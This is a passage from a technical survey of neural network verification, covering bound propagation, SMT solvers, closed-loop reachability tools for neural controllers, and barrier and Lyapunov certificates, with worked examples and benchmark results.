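which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound is the same as with linear relaxation. The lower bound is worse than the true minimum of 0, because the lower line has to be parallel to the upper one. In exchange, the tool gets the whole output set in one forward pass and needs no optimisation. PyRAT and CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, both work with zonotopes. CORA also uses the property itself to narrow the search, by repeatedly enclosing the inputs that could still be unsafe and discarding the rest.

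A star set is similar, but linear constraints can tie its variables together, so it can take the shape of any polytope, a solid with flat faces. Applying the weights again loses no precision. At an undecided neuron, the tool can take either an exact or an approximate step. The exact step splits the star in two, adding the constraint z ≥ 0 to one half and z ≤ 0 to the other, where it also sets the neuron's output to zero. The approximate step keeps a single star and adds a new variable bounded by the three lines of the triangle. The exact steps turn the example into four stars, and the largest y across them is 2. In a larger network, the number of stars can double at every undecided neuron, and finding a neuron's exact range requires linear programming.

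The tools nnenum and NNV use star sets, and both start with methods that need less computation. For the competition, NNV tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and finally the exact method where feasible. An exact analysis can return every counterexample rather than just one. If the limit in the example were 1.5, the star with both neurons on would show that the property fails whenever x₁ is above 0.75 and x₂ lies between −x₁ and x₁. An engineer repairing a network may find such a region more useful than a single point.

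### Learning from failed cases

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is one of several tools based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a specialised solver for a branch of mathematics, in this case linear arithmetic with ReLUs. The search treats each neuron's state as a true-or-false choice. When a combination of choices fails, it tries to use that failure to rule out other combinations.

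Reluplex already did a little of this. Suppose the solver has split eight neurons in turn and then finds a contradiction. If the contradiction follows from the first five splits alone, the solver can undo the last three all at once instead of trying the other setting of each.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, extends this approach by combining bounds on the network with conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind modern logic solvers. When the bounds show that a combination of neuron states cannot contain a counterexample, the tool records a rule excluding that combination. For example, if no counterexample can exist with neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, the tool can skip every later case that includes both. Plain branch and bound might prove the same fact again in many branches.

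No family of verifiers is best at everything. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using about 16 years of processor time and another year on GPUs. Of 2,500 robustness queries for ReLU networks that read handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five tools without GPU support, but only 42 were solved by all five. The second number is a little misleading, because a single weak tool is enough to make it small. His analysis of the 2022 competition is better evidence: nnenum and PeregriNN performed at a similar level on one group of networks, yet each solved many instances that the other could not. Someone verifying a particular network would therefore do well to try several tools rather than only the latest competition winner.

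### Looking for a counterexample first

Many tools search briefly for a counterexample before attempting a proof. Finding one immediately disproves the property, and if the property is true, the search wastes little time.

The usual method is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random allowed input, calculates how the output would change with each input, takes a step in the direction that moves the output fastest toward violating the property, and moves the input back into the allowed range if the step took it outside. Suppose the claim is that y in the example never exceeds 1.5. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, y equals 1. From there, y rises twice as fast as x₁, and small changes to x₂ have no effect. One step to x₁ = 0.8 gives y = 1.6, which refutes the claim.

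The search can also get stuck. At x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, both neurons are off and y is zero for all nearby inputs, so the search has no direction to follow. Tools therefore restart from many random points. When the developers of α,β-CROWN built a benchmark of image classifiers, they ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points to find and remove images that were easy to attack. Even that many attempts could miss the narrow spike described in the first section, because the function is flat everywhere else.

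Simple attacks find a large share of the known counterexamples. On the aircraft networks, SuperSimple found 38 of the 47. On a 2026 benchmark of hard image problems, it found 11, as many as α,β-CROWN. However, it proved none of the true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 27. Proving that no counterexample exists is much harder than finding one, and most of the methods in this section are for that purpose.

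### Training networks that are easier to verify

The difficulty of a proof also depends on the network. Two networks with the same layout and similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many neurons are undecided and how loose their bounds are. Certified training therefore makes provability one of its goals.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each training image. Certified training also considers a small range around each image, computes bounds on the outputs over that range, and penalises the worst result the bounds allow. It usually uses interval bounds because they are quick to compute and have to be recalculated for every image at every step. These bounds are loose on most networks, but certified training pushes the weights towards values that make them tighter. Some methods soften the penalty by mixing it with the error on inputs found by a gradient attack.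 A version from CORA's developers uses zonotopes.

Such training reduces accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a mixed method of this kind for the 2026 competition. Four of them sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The one with the best guarantees correctly classifies 83.54% of the test images. For 66.04% of the test images, its certified accuracy, α,β-CROWN also proved that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Training the same type of network to withstand changes of up to 8 steps reduces ordinary accuracy to 57.19% and certified accuracy to 35.49%.

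Even these networks are hard to verify. Kaulen ran 10,000 queries on each of the six, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. More than half of the timeouts were on the 2-step problem. For that problem he also trained a wider version of the network, which has higher ordinary accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%).

The wider network may still be the more robust of the two, because 1,433 of its queries timed out, compared with 658 for the narrower one, even though the verifier is one of the strongest available and had a quarter of an hour for each query. If the certified figures count timeouts as failures, as is usual, up to 74.61% of the wider network's answers could be robust, compared with at most 72.62% for the narrower one.

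## Computing where a robot or vehicle can go under a neural controller

Bounds on a network's output limit the commands a controller can give. To find where those commands can take the machine, a tool has to compute reachable sets for the controller and the plant together. Engineers call this closed-loop reachability analysis.

### One control period at a time

Most controllers run on a computer that updates the command at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use this to divide the problem into control periods. If R is the set of states that the machine can be in at the start of a period, the tool does the following:

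1. Compute a set Y that contains every command the network can give for a state in R.
2. Combine R and Y into one set of states with their commands.
3. Follow the plant's equations for one period. The command becomes an extra state whose rate of change is zero, which holds it constant.
4. Check every state that the machine can pass through during the period against the unsafe set.
5. Drop the command, and use the states at the end of the period as the next R.

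The check has to cover the whole time between commands because a robot could hit an obstacle and move clear of it before the next command. If the reachable sets never touch the unsafe region, the machine is safe for the time span analyzed. An overlap is inconclusive, so the toolbox CORA first simulates random runs. As Sasaki and colleagues describe, it then computes a reachable set for any run that breaks the safety rule, because a simulation alone is not a sound proof of failure.

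Computing the plant's motion is difficult because most differential equations have no exact formula for their solution. Tools instead compute a polynomial that approximates the solution, then prove a bound on its error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the usual method. The tool guesses a bound, puts the polynomial and the guessed error into the equation, and integrates. If the resulting error is within the guessed bound, the bound is valid. Otherwise the tool tries a larger one.

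Take a state x that changes at the rate −x, starts at some x₀ between −1 and 1, and moves for 0.1 seconds. A simple approximation is x₀(1 − t). Suppose the tool guesses that its error is at most 0.01. Integrating gives

x₀(1 − t) + x₀t²/2, with an error of at most 0.01t

This differs from the approximation by at most 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006, which is smaller than the guessed limit, so the limit holds. Repeating the calculation with 0.006 as the guess lowers the limit to 0.0056, and the true error is about 0.0048. A first guess of 0.001 would have failed because the integration would have returned 0.0051, which is larger than the guess.

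### Why the bounds grow

Even when every step is sound, the result can be useless. Consider a machine with one state x and a network that commands u = −0.5x. At each step, x moves to x + u. The network needs only two ReLU neurons:

u = −0.5 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, −x)

Suppose x starts anywhere between −1 and 1. Interval bounds put u between −0.5 and 0.5, which is exactly the range the network can output. But a tool that keeps only this interval must include the pair x = 1, u = 0.5, even though the network outputs −0.5 at x = 1. The next set therefore runs from −1.5 to 1.5. The bound grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step and reaches about 57.7 after ten steps. If the tool also keeps the relation u = −0.5x, the next state is 0.5x, so the bound halves at every step and is about 0.001 after ten.

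This looseness comes from lost dependency. The bound on the network was exact in this example, so a better network verifier would not have helped. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) makes the same point for linear plants, where adding the plant's part and the controller's part as two separate sets gives a valid but loose result.

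The other source is the wrapping effect, which can occur even without a controller. Suppose a plant rotates its two states by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool can only store upright boxes. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box with sides √2 times as long. The tool then rotates that larger box and encloses it again. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the sides of the box are 16 times as long. A zonotope can rotate with the set, which avoids the problem here. But nonlinear plants also bend their sets, and tools must regularly simplify complicated shapes to keep them small enough to compute with.

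A tool can reduce the build-up of error by treating several steps as one long function and bounding it from start to finish. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls this one-shot reachability. When Shen and Chou tested it on a network that predicts a robot's motion, bounding ten steps jointly gave slightly tighter sets than going step by step, but took about 100 times as long. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes GoTube, which avoids both the wrapping effect and the accumulation of errors by solving an optimisation problem over the starting states. However, its result is statistical, so the tube contains the true states only with a chosen level of confidence.

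### Keeping the command tied to the state

Even an approximate relation between u and x helps a lot. If the tool encloses each of the two neurons between parallel lines, as in the previous section, it finds that u differs from −0.5x by at most a quarter of the current bound on x. The next state then differs from 0.5x by at most the same amount, so the bound shrinks by a factor of 0.75 per step and is about 0.056 after ten steps. The main tools differ in how they store such a relation and in how much of it they keep when they switch between the network and the plant.

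Verisig accepts networks with smooth neurons, such as the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The sigmoid's slope is σ(1 − σ), so a neuron's output is the solution of a differential equation. Verisig converts the whole network into such equations and passes them, with the plant, to a tool for hybrid systems, which computes the reachable set. Every neuron adds a state, and Kochdumper and colleagues report that this makes Verisig slow.

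Its successor, Verisig 2.0, uses Taylor models instead. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. Verisig 2.0 turns a Taylor model of the state into a Taylor model of the command in the same variables. POLAR works similarly but approximates individual neurons with Bernstein polynomials, which it can build from a neuron's values at evenly spaced points. The weakness of both tools is that the interval has no link to the state, so it can grow in the same way as the bound in the first calculation above.

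**JuliaReach** uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. At each control step, it encloses the Taylor model in a zonotope and passes that through the network to get a zonotope of commands. Kochdumper and colleagues criticise this conversion because it loses dependencies. They were presenting a rival method, but their criticism is more credible because one of them, Christian Schilling, also develops JuliaReach.

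**CORA.** The rival method is now part of CORA. It uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow powers and products of the variables where an ordinary zonotope allows only the variables themselves. The points (α, α²) for α between −1 and 1, for example, form a curve that no ordinary zonotope can match. CORA replaces each neuron by a quadratic function and adds an interval for the error. For a ReLU whose input lies between −r and r, one of its formulas is

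(x + r)²/(4r)

which is never below the ReLU and at most r/4 above it. The parallel lines leave a gap of r/2, twice as wide. In the example the squares from the two neurons cancel, the bound shrinks by a factor of 0.625 per step, and after ten steps it is about 0.009.

CORA represents the possible states as a polynomial zonotope and computes a second one for the controller's commands. The two share variables, so combining them preserves the relation between states and commands. The number of terms grows with every layer of the network, so CORA has to discard detail to keep it manageable. Even so, on a spacecraft-docking problem in the 2026 competition, the reachable set grew uncontrollably although the simulated runs looked stable.

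Kochdumper and colleagues also compared running times. For a cruise-control problem with a tanh network (tanh is another smooth neuron function), Verisig found no proof, Verisig 2.0 took 1,512 seconds, POLAR took 312 seconds and CORA took 2 seconds. The times for the other tools came from those tools' own papers and were measured on different computers, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 100. However, CORA failed on a small two-state problem that POLAR solved in 3 seconds.

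**CROWN-Reach** analyses the network with the linear bounding method behind α,β-CROWN, and the plant with Flow*, a program that computes Taylor models. The network step takes a set of states and returns two linear functions of the state that bound the command from below and above. Shen and Chou write that POLAR and CROWN-Reach typically turn the Taylor model into a box before analysing the network, and so lose relations between the state variables. CROWN-Reach's developers, in the report by Sasaki and colleagues, write that they combine the linear bounds with the Taylor models symbolically. Both descriptions may be right, since the tool could use a box to decide where the linear bounds must hold and then insert the Taylor model into them. This would preserve the command's dependence on the state, but the bounds would be looser than necessary because they would also have to hold in corners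 of the box that the machine never reaches.

**NNV** passes star sets through the network. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain that it handles nonlinear plants by working with CORA and the model translator HyST. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) lists NNV among the approaches that chain separate tools, and proposes a single representation that keeps the same symbols throughout the control loop. Exact star sets have a further problem in closed loop, because every star can split again at the next control step. Kochdumper and colleagues note that early exact methods had to merge the pieces into one convex shape or box, which often made the result very loose.

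*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) shows how to compute exact sets without merging for a linear plant that moves in discrete steps. The method stores all the pieces in one object, with one yes-or-no variable for each neuron. The object grows at every control step because the network is applied again. A network the size of the cruise controller, with 100 neurons, would add 5,000 of these variables over 50 steps.

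In its simplest form, immrax takes a box of initial states and tracks only the box's lower and upper limits. It writes a differential equation for each limit, so a system with n state variables becomes one with 2n, and a single simulation of this larger system gives boxes that contain every run from the initial box. It uses CROWN's linear bounds on the neural controller's output. It also supports automatic differentiation, so it can calculate how the final box would change with each network weight. Developers can use this to train controllers with smaller reachable sets.

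Boxes are quick to compute, but they fit the reachable states loosely, and the excess builds up over time. In Shen and Chou's tests on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, up to 95% of immrax's results were infinite because the numbers overflowed. Shen and Chou wrote a competing tool, and they seem to have tested only immrax's box method, while immrax now also offers one based on polytopes. immrax also assumes that the network updates its command continuously, so its proofs apply to a slightly different system from one that holds each command until the next update. On a pendulum problem that three other tools verified with a held command, immrax found a violation under continuous control.

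### Splitting the starting set

When a result is too loose, a tool can split the starting set, as verifiers do with a network's inputs, and analyse the pieces in parallel. In the one-state example, splitting helps even the method that discards the relation between u and x. The centre of each piece halves at every step, as it should, and only the width grows, by a factor of 1.5. With 58 equal pieces, the bound after ten steps falls from 57.7 to just under 1.

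The number of pieces rises quickly with the number of steps and states. Keeping the same bound over twenty steps would take more than 3,300 pieces. Four such states, each split into 58 parts, would take 58⁴, or about 11 million pieces. Even halving each axis of a 12-state machine gives 4,096 pieces.

Tools therefore split the starting set only where it helps most. The quadrotor in the 2026 competition has 12 states and starts with uncertainty in six of them. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach cut three directions into eight parts each and one into two, which made 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. On a double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and took about a minute, while JuliaReach used 72 but took 14 minutes. The symbolic method from 2023 uses the surviving symbols to choose how to split the starting set.

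Training can reduce the need to split. The competition includes a small robot that has to drive around an obstacle, with two controllers of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained on sets of states instead of single states. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first controller and 25 for the second. CORA could verify the first only by splitting repeatedly, which took 412 seconds, and verified the second in 2.3 seconds.

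### Larger machines and wider sets

No plant in that competition has more than 12 states. Shen and Chou designed DiffReach for larger systems, and it runs on graphics processors. Ordinary Taylor models suit these processors badly because their number of terms varies. DiffReach keeps a fixed number: a linear term for each state, optionally a few terms that multiply a state by time, and an interval for the rest. For 72 states, a table of linear terms holds about 5,000 numbers, whereas a full set of quadratic terms would need several hundred thousand. DiffReach also forces CROWN's upper and lower lines to be parallel, which gives the network's bounds the same linear form. It can then pass those bounds to the plant analysis without first reducing them to a box.

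The largest test was a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 states, in which a spring-like force pulls each one towards the centre. The positions and velocities were uncertain by 0.05. The analysis covered 100 steps of 0.02 seconds and took 0.20 seconds to run, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. On average, the computed ranges of positions were 1.37 times as wide as those in 100,000 simulated runs. The real overestimate may be smaller, since random runs in so many dimensions probably miss the extremes.

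A planar robot arm with ten joints and 40 states was harder. The computed reachable area for the hand was 0.84 by 1.23, compared with 0.48 by 0.63 in simulation. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the area to 0.74 by 0.90 and took 0.39 seconds. In reporting these two results, Shen and Chou describe the mechanics and the number of inputs but mention no neural controller, so the tests may be better evidence about large plants than about large closed loops.

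Computation this fast lets a robot use reachable sets while it is moving. Shen and Chou built a planner that compares many possible action sequences and penalises those with large or unsafe reachable sets. On a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, it replanned about ten times a second. Its guarantees apply to a learned model of how the block moves. Contact between objects also remains a weakness of the method, as Shen and Chou acknowledge.

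Wide sets are hard to enclose tightly, even for small machines. A Taylor polynomial approximates a function around one point and can be badly wrong further away. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, illustrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1. The enclosure from a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is 30 million times too wide, and higher degrees make it worse because the series converges only for x between −0.2 and 0.2. Chebyshev polynomials spread their error over the whole interval, and at the same degree the enclosure is only 1.3 times too wide. Taylor polynomials have a similar limit when they approximate smooth switches between control modes, and the range in which they work narrows as the switch gets sharper.

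Xie and Alanwar tested Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials in the same reachability program. On two test loops of 100 steps, the Taylor version broke down at steps 17 and 21, while the Chebyshev version finished and proved the property. However, they had chosen starting sets between the two methods' limits, so a difference like this was certain. The largest starting set each version could handle is a fairer measure. Chebyshev polynomials enlarged it by 5% for a cruise controller and by up to 67% for a controller that steadies a cart, but made no difference for a ReLU controller. The proofs also assume that a standard numerical formula for the plant's motion is exact. Covering the real motion would require adding an error term at each step and another for the time between steps.

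### Disturbances and time limits

The analysis represents wind, bumps and sensor noise as a set of possible disturbances. In the definition that Kochdumper and colleagues use, the disturbance may take any value in this set at any moment, so the reachable set has to include the states that the worst sequence leads to. In the one-state example, a push of up to 0.1 at each step makes the exact bound settle at 0.2 instead of shrinking to zero. The bound computed with the parallel lines settles at 0.4, because the loose bounds on the network amplify the effect of the push.

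Some analyses cover less than this definition requires. In one competition problem, a car's acceleration is subject to a disturbance, which JuliaReach treats as an unknown constant. A constant disturbance can be much less harmful than a varying one. The disturbance here is at most 0.0001, so the simplification probably does not change the answer, but the proof does not cover a disturbance that varies.

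The analysis also covers only a limited time span, and the sets usually get looser as that span grows. Shen and Chou measured this for a quadrotor under a neural controller. Over the basic time span, the median volume of the reachable set was 1.9 times that of the simulated runs. Over five times that span, it was 18.6 times, excluding cases in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the ranges of the three tilt angles into eight pieces lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite cases from 42% to 24%.

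Frequent commands also make verification harder. In one pole-balancing problem from the competition, the controller updates its command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 control steps. CORA could verify it only after each side of the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its length, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because of the high update rate.

Occasionally, a finite computation bounds the state for all time. In the one-state example, every state between −1 and 1 moves to a state between −0.5 and 0.5, or between −0.6 and 0.6 with the disturbance. Since the new set lies inside the old one, the same argument applies at every later step, and x can never leave the original range. A tool that computes reachable sets finds such a containment only if its enclosures are tight enough. Other methods search directly for a set that the machine cannot leave, without following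 the machine through time.

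## Proving safety and stability with certificate functions

In the one-state example from the previous section, a single step of calculation proved that x stays in the range from −1 to 1. Certificate functions apply the same reasoning to sets of any shape. An engineer looks for a function of the state with a few properties that together guarantee something about the system's behavior at every later moment. Each property involves at most one step of the motion.

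### Barrier functions

A barrier function B proves safety. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or negative at every starting state.
2. B is positive at every unsafe state.
3. The motion never takes B from zero or below to a positive value.

Every run then starts at or below zero and stays there, so it can't reach an unsafe state however long it lasts.

Take a car that is d metres from a wall, moves towards it at v metres per second, and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The unsafe states are those with d below zero. The function −d meets the second condition but not the third, because a car one metre from the wall at 30 metres per second is still safe and about to crash. A better choice takes the stopping distance into account:

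B = v² − 10d

This is positive whenever d is negative. While the car brakes, v² and 10d both fall at the rate 10v, so B stays constant. Once the car has stopped, nothing changes. Any car that starts with B at or below zero therefore stays safe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs to start at least 40 metres from the wall.

This proof applies to a car that always brakes. With a control barrier function, it is enough that every state where B is at or below zero has at least one command that keeps B at or below zero. Software on the machine must then choose such a command, as some runtime safety filters do.

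### Lyapunov functions

A machine can stay safe without ever reaching its target. A drone that is meant to hover should return to its position after a gust of wind, and a Lyapunov function V can prove that it does. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along the motion until the machine is at the target. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) defines the region of attraction as the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target.

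For the one-state loop, in which x moves to 0.5x at each step, V(x) = x² works. One step changes it by

V(0.5x) − V(x) = 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x²

which is negative for every x except zero. V loses three quarters of its value at each step, so x converges to zero from any start. In general the decrease need not be so regular. But V can't fall below zero, so its decreases must eventually fade away, and for continuous functions on a closed, bounded region that V never lets the state leave, they can fade only near the target.

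Many systems converge to an equilibrium only from nearby states. If each step replaces x with x³, then V = x² decreases for x between −1 and 1 and increases outside that range. A run that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.125 and then approaches zero, while one that starts at 1.1 goes to 1.331 and then to about 2.36.

A tool usually checks that V decreases inside a box, but in a system with several state variables, the state can leave the box while V is still decreasing. Engineers therefore certify a set V < c that lies entirely inside the box. The state cannot leave this set, because V would have to increase. If the set also contains no unsafe state, V − c serves as a barrier, and one function proves both safety and convergence.

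### Training a network as the certificate

For most machines, nobody can write down a suitable function by hand. The older automatic method uses sum-of-squares programming, an optimisation technique, to search for a polynomial. Neural networks can represent a wider range of functions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites the universal approximation theorem, which says that networks can approximate any continuous function. But training only makes the conditions hold on samples, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) stresses that a learned certificate gives no guarantee until someone has verified it.

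The standard remedy is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a candidate function. The verifier either proves that it meets the conditions or returns a state that violates them, which the learner adds to its training data before trying again. In the braking example, the learner might begin with the rule that speed must not exceed distance, or B = v − d. The verifier could return the state in which the car is 20 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second, where B is zero. Each second, distance is shrinking by 20 metres while speed drops by only 5 metres per second, so B rises and the third condition fails. Enough corrections should push the boundary to the curve v² = 10d or inside it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls it unintuitive to pair an imprecise learner with a formal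 verifier, but reports that the method works on many different problems. The tool FOSSIL runs this loop for both barrier and Lyapunov functions.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe what goes wrong in practice. They write the safety rule as h(x) ≤ 0 and aim for one particular barrier, the largest value that h will ever take if the machine starts at x. This is an ideal choice for a given controller, because it is zero or negative at exactly those states from which the controller stays safe. It also satisfies a simple equation:

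B(x) = max( h(x), B(next x) )

For a system with six state variables, solving the equation on a grid with 100 points per axis would take a trillion points, so researchers train a network to reduce the difference between the equation's two sides at randomly sampled states. They give later violations less weight so that training converges. This weighting alone makes the certified region too large, and the network introduces further errors.

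The network therefore starts with many counterexamples, but a verifier finds only one per call. Yang and colleagues first run a gradient search from 1,000 states at once, and call the verifier only when the search finds almost nothing. The violations lie near the boundary of the region, where an ordinary gradient search stalls because it keeps running into the boundary. Their search moves along the boundary instead.

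Correcting the counterexamples can shrink the region, because shrinking it is the easiest way to satisfy the conditions. A network that is positive everywhere violates none of the conditions, but it certifies no states. The region did vanish in some of the experiments. To counter this, the training procedure also searches for safe states just outside the region that enter it in one step, and trains the network to include them. Adding such a state to a valid region always gives another valid region.

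### Turning the loop into one network

The third barrier condition involves a controller, a plant and two uses of the certificate. Yang and colleagues join them into a single network with two outputs, which an ordinary verifier can check:

```
state x ---> certificate -----------------------------> y1 = B(x)
state x ---> controller ---> plant ---> certificate --> y2 = B(next x)
                             (the plant also receives x)
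```

The verifier then looks for a state in the allowed box with y1 ≤ 0 and y2 > 0. If there is none, no step leads out of the region. The verifier uses a second network, with outputs B(x) and h(x), to check in the same way that the region contains no unsafe state. Neither check involves time, and the plant is encoded as additional network layers.

The verifier has to consider the outputs y1 and y2 together. For the one-state loop, B(x) = |x| − 1 is a valid barrier, and two ReLU neurons can compute it. Over the box from −3 to 3, y2 reaches 0.5, so bounding y2 alone is not enough. However, y2 is positive only when |x| > 2, where y1 is also positive.

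Yang and colleagues verify with mixed-integer programming, which requires every part to be piecewise linear. When the plant or the safety rule is nonlinear, they first train a small ReLU network to approximate it. They also train the networks to have fewer linear pieces, because without such measures a small certificate for a four-state system could take more than two hours to verify.

### Cersyve: certificates for nine control tasks

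The cersyve benchmark has nine tasks with two to six states. Each task comes with two versions of a certificate, one from after the first round of training and one from after fine-tuning. In the original study, which used an eight-core desktop processor, the method found a verified certificate for every task.

| Task | States | Share of safe states certified | Fine-tuning (s) | Final proof (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
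| Double integrator | 2 | 94% | 29 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 96% | 31 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 91% | 175 | 11.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 75% | 185 | 1.4 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 91% | 55 | 2.9 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 40% | 83 | 171.5 |
| Point mass | 4 | 59% | 322 | 48.2 |
| Robot dog | 5 | 87% | 334 | 311.9 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 40% | 854 | 5.5 |

Yang and colleagues estimated what share of the safe states the certificate included. They sampled states and counted a state as safe if a 100-step simulation from it broke no rule. For the cart and the robot arm, the certificate left out about 60% of the safe states. An operator who trusted only certified states would have to avoid these.

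Proof time depended little on the number of states. The arm has six states and linear dynamics, and its proof took 5.5 seconds, while the nonlinear cart with four states needed almost three minutes. For the arm, finding a certificate took longer than proving it valid. The verifier rejected 14 candidates before accepting one, whereas in five of the nine tasks it accepted the first.

The robot dog example shows why verification matters. Other researchers had trained a certificate for the dog without verifying it, and used that certificate in a safety filter on a real robot. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that the certificate classified as safe, but from which the simulated dog broke the safety rule. Their own network excluded that state.

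VNN-COMP 2026 used 12 cersyve instances. Ladner and colleagues report that six hold and six have counterexamples, which probably correspond to fine-tuned and early certificates for six of the tasks. Three tools solved all 12. The fastest, α,β-CROWN, took roughly one to three seconds per proof, much less than the five minutes for the robot dog. However, the competition used GPUs, and 12 instances are too few to include both versions of all nine tasks. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, found all six counterexamples but proved none of the six instances that hold. Proving a good certificate usually requires splitting because each output is positive in some parts of the box and negative in others.

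### LSNC-ReLU: a hovering quadrotor

The other benchmark concerns Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its six states are two positions, a tilt angle and their rates of change. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together. An earlier formulation required the Lyapunov function to decrease throughout a box, and for the quadrotor a gradient attack could always find a state where it did not. The new formulation requires the decrease only inside the region to be certified, which also led to larger verified regions. In a harder version, the controller gets six laser distance readings instead of the state, and another network estimates the state from them. The paper presents this as the first formal neural certificate for such a quadrotor.

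These models became a VNN-COMP benchmark in 2024. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a single ONNX file that contains a ReLU controller, a quadratic Lyapunov function and the quadrotor's nonlinear equations. LSNC-ReLU replaces the equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. More verifiers can read this version, but their proofs apply to the approximation rather than the original equations.

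The controller and Lyapunov function in LSNC-ReLU come from the training method in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, 2024). The method uses certified training instead of reacting to counterexamples. It also splits regions with poor bounds into smaller ones, which it later passes to the verifier. Shi reports larger regions of attraction and faster verification.

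Each instance concerns a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a tool from Stony Brook University, each solved all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any. The benchmark may favour α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed it, because the networks were trained to have good bounds of the kind that tool computes. Vibecheck's equal result suggests that this is not the whole explanation. A proof shows that V falls within the ring. When c₁ is above zero, the ring excludes the target hovering position and the states closest to it, so the proof does not cover them.

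### Few states and a bounded box

Six state variables is close to the current limit for certificate-based proofs. Yang and colleagues report that most earlier methods handled fewer than four, and describe two studies with six that needed hours of training and certified only small regions. Shen and Chou's reachability tool handled 72, but only for a small starting set and a short time. A certificate, by contrast, has to satisfy its conditions at every state in a large region, and counterexamples become rarer and harder to find as state variables are added. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) adds that most methods rely on logic solvers whose running time grows exponentially with deep networks.

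One way around this is to run the learned certificate and controller many times and accept a probabilistic guarantee. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) instead proposes verifying the certificate only around the states that the system reaches while it operates.

The step-by-step argument also has gaps. Cersyve's plants move in discrete steps without disturbances, so a proof does not cover gusts of wind or the motion between steps. Yang and colleagues also treat the box of allowed states as the entire state space. If the plant can leave the box from a certified state, the next step starts where nobody has checked the conditions. A third query would show whether the plant can leave the box from any certified state.

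### When the plant model is itself learned

The six cersyve tasks with nonlinear dynamics and all of LSNC-ReLU replace the plant with a neural network that approximates its dynamics. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch with real robots but argue that the benchmark is still valid because the approximate system can be treated as the system to verify. That is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a proof about a real robot needs an additional step to account for the mismatch.

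A known bound on the model's error would be enough to repair the proof. Suppose the learned model predicts that x moves to 0.5x, and the real machine may end up as much as 0.01 away from that. V = x² is then guaranteed to decrease only while |x| > 0.02, so the machine provably gets close to the target at zero but may not settle there. A barrier function B needs a safety margin. If B changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, a prediction error of 0.01 can raise it by up to 0.03, so the verifier has to show that B is at most −0.03 at the predicted next state. This margin usually shrinks the certified region.

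The source of that limit depends on the plant. The planar quadrotor has known equations, so a tool could bound the difference between them and the network over the whole box, which is another verification problem. For the robot dog, which has no known equations, Yang and colleagues fitted a network to recorded motions of the dog under its controller. A low error on those motions does not limit the error at states the dog never visited.

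## Systems that see through cameras and sonar

The proofs so far assumed that a controller receives the machine's state, or a few readings with a known relation to it. A camera image has no such relation, because no known equation computes its pixels from everything that affects them. As Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) explain in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, a picture of a car 5 metres ahead depends on the distance, but also on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

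Perspective geometry provides an equation for a few simple scenes. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such analysis of a landing system. The analysis gives strong guarantees, but it required expert modelling and applies only to that system.

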